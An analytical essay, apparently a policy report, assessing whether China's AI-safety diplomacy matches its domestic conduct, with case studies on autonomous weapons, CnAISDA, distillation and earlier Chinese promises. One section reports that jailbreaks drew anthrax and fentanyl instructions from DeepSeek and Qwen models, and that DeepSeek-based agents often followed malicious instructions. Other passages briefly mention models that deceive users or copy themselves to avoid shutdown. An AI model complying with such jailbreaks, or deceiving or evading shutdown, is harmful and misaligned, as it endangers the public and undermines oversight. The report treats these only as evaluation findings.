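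Chen Yixin's remedies also differ from the language Chinese diplomats use. The first is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data, according to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. International cooperation comes last, after new technology, better laws and more imaginative propaganda. Henry Gao, the law professor, told the New York Times that Beijing was going into the talks with Washington seeing AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" rather than as a shared humanitarian mission. He also thought China would never trade its political security for an international safety agreement.

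On chips, what Chen Yixin wrote matches what Xi tells foreigners. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) points out that Chen's complaint about technology controls in the name of national security echoes Xi's Shanghai speech. Bloomberg also notes that Chen did not mention American companies' calls for a slowdown, which Dario Amodei had renewed the day before.

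The sharpest contrast between home and abroad is on military AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative urges major powers to be prudent about it. In an April 2026 article in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, described it as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). A government can want both better weapons and rules for using them, and China said openly as early as its 2017 AI plan that it wanted military uses. But foreign officials would be wrong to take "prudent" to mean that China was holding back, a mistake that Chen's readers would not make.

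His article is poor evidence of a plan to lull the Americans. He published it on the magazine's public account just before a summit, named two American products as threats, and described the technology as a contest. A government trying to put the Americans at ease would probably have asked him to delay it until after the summit.

### The meaning of *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety, which usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from enemies. English versions of Chinese texts translate it differently. In the official English version of the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". In Xinhua's report of the April 2025 Politburo session, the same word becomes "safe", and AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". When Chinese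 AI companies signed a pledge about *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used both words, "AI safety and security".

Colville argues in a 2025 article for China Media Project that "safety" in Chinese AI policy also covers political control, and that Western researchers who see a growing consensus on AI safety pay too little attention to this. His main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require companies to guard against 31 risks and test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. Violations of the Party's "core socialist values" are first on the list of risks. The sample questions treat democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity and suggest that academic research or public art can be a form of extremism.

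Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and replied that the government was working hard to protect the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some but also promoted the government's own work. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standards, so most signatories knew that their government's idea of safety included politics.

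This shows that *anquan* includes censorship and that the regulator puts censorship first, but not that the word means only censorship. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and TC260's framework has a long discussion of models that deceive their users. A regulator can worry both about chatbots that support independence for Taiwan and about chatbots that lie to their makers.

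The phrase "loss of control" is also vague in Chinese. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term, *shikong*. In ordinary use, it can mean that a machine or a person stops behaving as rules or people require, or that people lose the ability to manage something. The word could cover both a model that copies itself to avoid being shut down and a flood of political rumours online. This vagueness supports Rebecca Arcesati's doubt about what Xi meant by the phrase in Shanghai.

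This probably reflects a different concept more than deceit. The regulator published its list of risks, the sample questions are online, and the Tsinghua researchers published their glossary in Chinese and English. If Chinese translators had been trying to hide the political meaning, they would have chosen "safety" for the 2023 Initiative, because it sounds more harmless, but they chose "security". It would become deception if a foreign official asked a Chinese diplomat whether the word covered political speech and the diplomat falsely said it did not.

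### Two studies of Chinese texts

Anyone who quotes only a few speeches can be accused of cherry-picking. Two studies published in 2025 covered many documents to reduce this problem.

In *What Does China Want?*, published in *International Security*, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan drew on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to examine how Chinese writers and leaders use three expressions: "struggle", "the rise of the East and decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power that worries mostly about the stability of its regime, and that its aims abroad are limited and have changed little. On this view, American hawks have mistaken domestic slogans for plans of conquest.

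The study is a useful correction to writers who build a theory on one translated phrase. But it isn't about AI, and the third expression is weak evidence on whether China is deceiving anyone, because a Chinese leader who did want to replace the United States would also deny it, perhaps often. The other two are more informative, since Party writers use them mainly with one another. Rush Doshi, who also read Party texts in bulk, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They disagree partly because Doshi gives more weight to memoirs and to China's actions, while the three scholars give more weight to how often and in what context a phrase occurs.

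The second study, by Siddiqui and colleagues, is about AI and uses mostly domestic texts. The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes its priorities to its own people. They sorted 430 passages by the type of risk or the method of governing AI, then judged how far the two countries agreed on each.

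They found strong agreement that AI systems should be reliable and that users should know how they work. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. The two sides often named the same danger but understood it differently. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the test was whether a system would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it already is with the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography in its "content security" tests.

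The researchers found some concern in the Chinese documents about losing control of models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but the subject was far more common in the American documents. By then, Zhang Jun had warned the Security Council about a "runaway wild horse". This is the best textual evidence for a gap between what China says at home and abroad, since its diplomats were expressing a fear in New York that appeared only occasionally in domestic documents.

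An innocent explanation for the difference is that most Chinese AI rules of that period dealt with products already on sale, such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots, while a speech at the UN can look further ahead. The domestic texts also changed soon afterwards, with the Third Plenum study guide in July 2024 and TC260's first framework that September. A sceptic could say these later texts were also meant to deceive. But by then the possibility raised at the UN also worried many Western researchers, whose work Chinese experts follow closely, so the concern may be sincere.

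The study has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Chinese companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents, while Party bodies wrote three, which supplied only 25 of the 241 Chinese passages. On the American side, executive bodies supplied 161 of 189 passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They were also looking for topics the two governments could discuss, so they had a reason to notice agreement. The most important limit is that they compared China with the United States. Testing for double talk would require applying the same method to what the same Chinese bodies tell domestic and foreign audiences.

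### Whether domestic texts are propaganda too

The main objection to this comparison is that the Party also writes its published domestic texts to influence readers. The leadership approves Xinhua's reports of Politburo sessions, and Chinese officials know that foreigners will read them. Cowhig, for example, posted his translation of Chen Yixin's article on the day the article appeared. If Chinese leaders were carefully deceiving other countries, they would keep incriminating statements out of People's Daily and put them in classified documents.

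In 2013 the Chinese Communist Party circulated an internal notice, known as Document No. 9, which warned officials against constitutional democracy, independent journalism and other Western ideas. Outsiders saw the text only because somebody leaked it. A similar internal notice about AI could exist.

The usual reply is that officials have to act on what the Party publishes. Secret documents reach a limited number of people, but provincial regulators, company lawyers and standards committees work from public ones. If Xi told all of them to keep AI controllable while wanting the opposite, many would do as he said, and he would have to correct them quietly one by one. The reply is strongest for specific instructions, such as the 2,000 test questions, because a company that ignores them may not get permission to launch its chatbot. It is weaker for slogans about risk awareness, which officials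 can repeat and then ignore.

The reply also applies only to deceptions that need many people's help. A secret plan to let Chinese companies race without restraint would probably show up in domestic instructions, because thousands of officials would have to know about it. A plan to use safety talks to slow the Americans down would need perhaps a few dozen diplomats and advisers, and no published documents. The match between Xi's domestic and foreign speeches is fairly good evidence against the first plan but provides very little evidence about the second.

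## Whether China's conduct on AI matches its words

Officials can easily coordinate speeches, so China's conduct is better evidence of what its leaders want, especially when keeping a commitment would mean giving up a useful weapon or a quick product launch. Economists call an action a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make. China has sent few costly signals on AI, and in several areas its conduct falls short of its words, though a shortfall alone does not show deception.

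### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human help. On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation said China wanted a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The delegates stressed that the ban would cover only use, so countries could still design, build, test and store such weapons. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

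The contest did not break a promise, because the delegates had not offered to stop development. But anyone who had heard only that China wanted to ban killer robots would have misunderstood its position.

The value of the offer also depended on which weapons it covered. A few days earlier the Chinese government had released a position paper that did not support a ban and that defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, as an article in Lawfare pointed out. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum, lists all five features in the definition:

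1. The weapon is lethal, with a big enough explosive charge to kill. A drone that only jams radios or takes pictures does not count.
2. It is autonomous, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task. If a person approves each target, the weapon falls outside the definition.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started. A working recall button is enough to exclude a weapon.
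4. It is indiscriminate, killing and maiming whatever the conditions, scenario or target. A weapon that attacks only tanks does not count.
5. It evolves, which means that it learns from its surroundings by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected. A weapon whose software stays the same in the field does not count.

If a commander sent fifty armed drones over a valley to find and destroy tanks, and nobody approved the individual strikes, most campaigners against killer robots would want a treaty to cover the swarm. It has the first feature and arguably the second. But it lacks the other three, because the commander can call the drones back, they attack only tanks, and their software doesn't change in flight. Lacking any one of them would be enough to exempt it.

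To fall under the ban China proposed, a weapon would have to ignore its own side's orders to stop, attack friendly troops as readily as the enemy, and change in ways its makers did not foresee. No sensible army would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so China was offering to give up almost nothing. It has kept the definition since. In 2022 it used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and treated other kinds as acceptable. China (2025) said in a November working paper that it supported all work under the convention, but this commits it to nothing further.

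China's proposed definition of autonomous weapons covered nothing an army might build. A government that feared these weapons would have proposed a broader one, so the definition is fairly strong evidence against real concern. It fits self-interest well, because China gained a reputation for restraint without limiting its army. The evidence for deception is weaker. The Chinese government published the definition, and its delegates said openly that the ban covered only use, so the diplomats in Geneva knew what China was offering. Members of the public who saw only the headline may not have. Of all China's commitments on AI, this one comes closest to misleading people with true statements, but a government that merely wanted to keep its options open would have made much the same proposal. The United States opposed any new treaty, so on paper China's position was the more restrictive of the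 two.

### Military summits and the army's plans

The Dutch government hosted the first in a series of international summits on responsible military AI in February 2023. China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing its short "call to action". At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, most of the governments present, including those of China and the United States, declined to endorse the final declaration.

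These texts were not binding, so China could have signed all three and given up almost nothing. A government trying to lull its rivals would have had good reason to sign them and then ignore them, so China's two refusals are modest evidence against the deception reading. They are also slight evidence against real concern, though China may have objected to the forum more than to the content. Xi and Biden affirmed human control over nuclear weapons two months after the Seoul text called for it, and China usually prefers to discuss such matters at the UN.

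The army's general plans for AI are public. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities, and in September 2025 the army paraded new drones through Beijing in front of foreign leaders. Other large armies are doing the same things, so these plans are almost equally likely under all three readings. But because the plans are public, it is hard to believe that Chinese leaders want foreigners to think the army has no interest in AI.

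Outsiders know much less about how much Chinese commanders will let machines decide. The US Defense Department has a public directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. China has published nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot check the army's practice against what Xi has said about human control. This is evidence against his sincerity, because a short public rule would be an easy way to back up the promise. The evidence is slight, though, because the Chinese army rarely publishes its internal rules on anything.

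### China's counterpart to a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and by early 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

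CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had warned about catastrophic risks well before the government backed them. At the launch, CnAISDA called for early-warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry supported it or what their relationship was.

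In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and a budget of £50 million a year, and tested companies' models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA did no testing itself. Some of its members did, but outsiders found the quality of their tests hard to judge. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

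Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions, while the experts who built it are genuinely worried. Other countries had initially left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as a way to join the discussions. CnAISDA did soon have some presence at home. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety in China, reports in its *Special Edition* that CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025.

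CnAISDA's English-only website and its English name, which puts safety first, are weak evidence of deception. A showpiece would be expected to have both, but anyone who reads Chinese can see the Chinese name. CnAISDA was built out of existing organisations, but so were the institutes in Canada, France and India. Its lack of money and staff is stronger evidence that the leadership was not deeply concerned, since leaders who feared catastrophe could easily have paid for a hundred testers. CnAISDA is therefore moderate evidence that the leadership acted from self-interest, and good evidence that its founders acted from real concern.

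### What Chinese laboratories do and publish

Chinese researchers went from publishing a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by the middle of 2026. These figures come from Concordia AI's database, as reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit to Chinese AI researchers. The growth is good evidence that many Chinese scientists take the subject seriously, since dozens of technical papers a month would be an odd way to impress foreigners, most of whom will never read them. It is weaker evidence about the government, which permits and partly funds the research but doesn't have to act on it.

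Companies publish far less about the safety of their own products. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those had results published by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and escape from human control.

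The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A count of every release since 2021 must include many minor variants that nobody would test separately, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their most important models, and Chinese developers have published nothing as broad for theirs.

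Secrecy about accidents is a related problem. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. American law does not require public disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing incidents. Colville also describes how Z.ai (the international name of the Chinese company Zhipu) published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, saying they were already public. Z.ai later removed the list from its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

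China's 2025 Action Plan proposes that countries share information about AI threats, which is harder when a government channels such information to itself. But security agencies everywhere like to see software flaws before their rivals do, so the episode is only modest evidence, and mostly for the self-interest reading.

Some Chinese companies have also shown signs of caution. In the autumn of 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A staged release delays sales, so it is a small costly signal of the company's caution, but it is evidence about Beijing's intentions only if officials asked for it.

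Visitors to the July 2026 conference in Shanghai noticed a gap between official speeches and company practice. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by the Asia Society, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) recount that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety could have been the researcher's own. Graylin, however, found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of following rules and rarely thought about losing control of AI. Several people told him that American chip restrictions made this worse, because a company short of computing power will cut its safety tests first. That argument suits people who want chips, but it may be true, since testing uses computing power that a company could spend on training.

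### Binding rules at home

China restricts AI companies more tightly than the United States does in some respects. Since 2023 companies have had to file or register public chatbots with the authorities, in a process that resembles licensing and includes tests for forbidden content and discrimination, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. In April 2026 the government issued rules for AI companions, which are chatbots that offer emotional relationships. The rules require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

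These rules slow Chinese companies down and lose them customers. They show that the Party will hold back a profitable industry when it cares enough, which weakens the idea that all Chinese talk of safety is for show. The gaps in the rules are therefore better evidence of the Party's priorities. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern what AI products do to users, and developers take on no extra duties as their models become more capable. The government's technical committee listed loss of control as a risk, but in a voluntary framework. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law, they added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

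According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low policy concern because it was unlikely to happen soon. The government's conduct fits this view much better than it fits strong fear of losing control of AI. That conduct is fairly strong evidence of real concern about political content, children and public order, and modest evidence that the leadership is not yet very worried about runaway AI.

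None of this makes Xi's warnings about loss of control deceptive. He called for measures to prevent it without claiming that China had taken them, and people often warn about dangers they have done little to reduce. American companies also face no binding federal limits on how capable a model may be.

### Independent tests of Chinese models

If Chinese regulators treated misuse by terrorists or criminals as an urgent danger, Chinese models should be hard to misuse. In December 2025, researchers at China Media Project tested Chinese models with jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model ignore its safety rules. They reported in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max both gave them instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl. Their method had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it, and it closed the researchers'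 accounts after they tried one of the prompts. The researchers also found in DeepSeek's own technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on competing ones.

These were informal tests of a few models. In the same year, the US government's AI testing centre found a similar weakness: software agents built on DeepSeek's models were twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, but DeepSeek's own figures support the same conclusion. Part of the difference may come from the models being open, because anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. That does not explain the result on DeepSeek's own website, where the company says it has an additional system to control risks.

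In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked independent experts to grade eight AI companies. All three Chinese companies got a D or worse, and none had a public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. No American company did better than a C. The reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

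Chinese organisations also publish unflattering results. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low found in its own tests that most coding models lacked adequate protection against use in cyberattacks. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry and a member of CnAISDA, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026 and promised to publish the results. Participation is voluntary, which limits what the tests can show about the industry.

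Weak protections are poor evidence of deception, because a government trying to convince the world that Chinese AI was safe would be unlikely to let companies release models that anyone can download and trick within minutes. They are better evidence of the Party's priorities. It requires companies to test whether chatbots will discuss Taiwanese independence, but seems to care less whether they will explain how to make anthrax. This is modest evidence against the claim that fear of misuse drives Chinese policy.

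### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies said the companies had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese users by going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and by having teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work.

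Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had attributed such campaigns to seven laboratories by October. It notes that these disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on distillation.

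China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation was a normal technique, that American companies had distilled many Chinese models themselves, and that Washington was applying double standards to protect a monopoly (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry has a point that distillation is common and often legitimate. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish models for anyone to download, while Anthropic sells access under terms that forbid distillation and does not sell to users in China. In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not mention resellers or false accounts, which were the most serious part of the accusation.

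The published evidence for state direction is thin. The American agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A government can be aware of something without approving it, and can approve it without ordering it. Six competing companies that are short of computing power have an obvious reason to copy better models without being told to, and companies commonly share subscriptions to save money. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which makes it likelier that officials knew what DeepSeek was doing but doesn't show that they ordered it.

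The accusers also have interests. Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to cheaper Chinese models, and Anthropic has asked Washington for tighter controls on chips. Only Anthropic can see its account records, so outsiders cannot check its figures. Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, and American officials who wanted to justify sanctions had reason to stress its scale. These interests don't make the accusation false, because a company that loses money to false accounts has good reason to investigate them as well as to exaggerate what it finds.

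If the accusation is true, Chinese companies, not China's diplomats, deceived American companies about who their customers were. China has never promised that its companies would not distil foreign models. The nearest commitment is in the 2023 Initiative, which recommends that companies obey local law when they sell AI abroad, but these companies were buying it. Copying fits the self-interest reading best, because it shows that Chinese companies want the abilities of American models and will take shortcuts to get them. It would strongly support the deception reading only if officials had organised it while promising foreign governments that they were preventing it.

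The denial is a little more suspicious than the copying. If Commerce Ministry officials knew about the false accounts when they called the accusations groundless, they made a misleading public statement about AI, though it was about what Chinese companies had done, not what China wants from cooperation. That would be slight evidence that the government will mislead foreigners about AI when the truth is embarrassing, but few people would doubt that any government would do this.

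Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, answered the accusation by saying that China's progress in AI came from its high level of self-reliance. Yet people in the industry told Graylin that the most advanced Chinese models were still mostly trained on foreign chips, which companies accessed through partners outside China. Her statement therefore left a false impression, but it exaggerated China's strength, whereas a government biding its time would be expected to understate it.

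### Openness

Xi has praised open source to foreign audiences for years, and Chinese companies have matched his words by letting anyone download some of their best models. The policy also brings them customers, so it is almost equally likely whether China's calls for cooperation come from self-interest or from real concern.

Beijing may now be changing course. In July 2026, Chinese agencies were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, but laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no pressure to close their models. By the end of October, China had introduced new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI judged that these would not end open-weight releases. Since 2023, China has condemned other countries' restrictions on the supply of AI, so its own controls make it look hypocritical.

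The restrictions would be evidence of deception if Xi had already decided on them when he praised openness in Shanghai in July and wanted his listeners to think otherwise. But governments often discuss restrictions for months without deciding anything, and the controls that followed seem to have left most open models alone. The episode moderately favours self-interest over the other two readings, since China defended openness while it lacked technology and began to limit exports once it had technology worth keeping.

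## How China has kept earlier international promises

Most of China's promises about AI are too recent or too vague for anyone to tell whether China has kept them, so people who distrust these promises usually argue from older ones. They often cite two assurances that Xi gave at a White House press conference with President Obama on 25 September 2015. One was about commercial hacking, and the other was about the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that several countries claim. American officials later accused China of breaking both.

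Timing can sometimes show whether a government lied when it made a promise or changed its mind later. A government that changed its mind will usually have complied for a while, whereas one that lied will often have carried on as before or already had contrary plans when it made the promise.

### Commercial hacking

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, US Steel and other companies. By the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that Obama was ready to impose sanctions, which would have overshadowed Xi's visit. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Beijing responded by sending one of the Party's highest-ranking officials to negotiate.

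In 2015, Obama announced that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The commitment covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018). Spying for national security remained acceptable, so Segal and Laskai point out that a hacker who stole from a defence contractor might not break the agreement.

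At first the pledge seemed to work. The US security company FireEye counted 262 break-ins, 182 of them into networks in the United States, between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese interests. The monthly number fell from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

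But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One of them collected data about navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016, both before and after the September pledge. FireEye noted that such software has military uses, so this theft might have fallen outside the agreement. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so its total would also have fallen if the hackers had become more skilful.

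The evidence against China built up slowly. In April 2018 a CNAS commentary still found little sign of intrusions that blatantly broke the terms, though it suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement had encouraged Chinese hackers to make their work easier to deny. The U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center judged in *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) that Chinese activity continued, but at lower volumes than before the pledge. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

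A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking into firms that store and manage other companies' data, and alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*. The State Department said more cautiously that it was "concerned" that the hacking violated the commitment.

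China denied the US charges of cyber espionage. *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says* (Zhou, 2018) quotes the foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying as saying that the government "had never participated in, or supported anyone, stealing commercial secrets". This is hard to believe, because FireEye had traced years of such theft to a unit of the Chinese army. Xi had also promised in 2015 to stop such theft, which would have been unnecessary if Hua was right.

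Segal and Laskai give two possible reasons for the hackers' return. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to gain diplomatic credit for a change it had already planned, which was to move the work from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilful ones in the intelligence service. Or it may have lost its reason to comply when the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs.

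The timing of the hacking suggests that Beijing never meant to stop. The State Department says the hacking of data-storage firms dated back to at least 2014, so it started before the pledge and continued after it. In another case, American prosecutors described break-ins by three Chinese nationals that ran until May 2017, about a year before the trade war. But FireEye doubted that the government directed all 72 groups equally, so some hackers may have ignored an order that Xi sincerely gave. China very probably broke the pledge, and it is somewhat more likely than not that at least part of its leadership expected to do so from the start.

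### The Spratly Islands

By September 2015 China had built artificial islands on several Spratly reefs with dredged sand. Obama told reporters that he had raised the "militarization of disputed areas" with Xi. Xi then said, through an interpreter, that construction on the islands did "not target or impact any country, and China does not intend to pursue militarization".

Xi's 2015 remark on militarization surprised many American officials, and it was not clear what he meant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left the remark out of its summary, *Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama of the US Jointly Meet* (2015), which does include the hacking pledge. State media did report it, in Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015). Nansha is the Chinese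 name for the Spratlys. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* (2016) argues that Xi was clearly talking about those islands alone, so China's actions elsewhere in the South China Sea did not break his word.

In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a Washington research project that studies satellite images, found large anti-aircraft guns and probable short-range defence systems at every Chinese outpost in the Spratly Islands. The following March, AMTI (2017) judged that the military facilities on the three largest reefs were largely complete and that China could send combat aircraft and missile launchers there at any time. In September 2020 the State Department accused Xi of breaking his promise on military bases there and said that China had deployed anti-ship missiles, according to The Washington Times (2020). The American commander in the region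 said that the bases also held fighter aircraft by March 2022, according to *China 'breaks pledge' on military bases in South China Sea* (Wood, 2022).

Chinese officials at first stressed lighthouses and disaster relief. After the guns became public knowledge, the defence ministry said it was "legitimate for China to deploy necessary defense facilities" (The Diplomat, 2016). The navy's commander, Wu Shengli, had already said in January 2016 that the amount of defences would depend entirely "on the level of threat we face", according to *Defining Militarisation*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. In the South China Morning Post, Valencia similarly argued that the weapons were defensive and that China was not the only country militarising the area.

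In September 2015, Xi said China did not "intend" to militarise its Spratly outposts. Many analysts called this a pledge, but The Diplomat (2018) calls it "far more diplomatically ambiguous", because "intend" let China make its plans depend on later events. Xi was still describing what China intended at the time, so later events excuse him only if they changed China's plans. China had guns on every outpost within fifteen months, and a government needs longer than that to plan three air bases, so the army probably had plans in September 2015 that the Americans would have called militarisation.

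Xi may have used the word in a narrower sense that excluded defensive weapons. But he was answering a complaint about the arming of reefs, so he had good reason to know how his listeners would take it. The Diplomat also credits the remark with helping China build for several years with little interference. Of the earlier promises, this is the most convincing example of a Chinese leader creating a false belief about China's aims.

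### Hong Kong

China promised in the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a treaty signed in 1984, that Hong Kong would enjoy "a high degree of autonomy, except in foreign and defence affairs" after Britain handed it over in 1997. The territory would keep its legal system and its freedoms of speech, assembly and the press, and these policies would "remain unchanged for 50 years", until 2047.

China kept much of its treaty promise to Britain on Hong Kong for about two decades. The city's courts and newspapers remained far freer than any on the mainland, although Beijing and the city's democrats quarrelled over elections. After mass protests in 2019, China imposed a national security law in June 2020 that created broad offences such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces. The authorities then jailed opposition politicians, and the leading pro-democracy newspaper closed. When Beijing rewrote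 the election rules in March 2021, the British government declared that China was in a "state of ongoing non-compliance" with the treaty. Britain could see this from the laws China had published.

Chinese officials say that the security law restored order and that Hong Kong still has its own system. They also deny that Britain has any right to supervise the city. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance.

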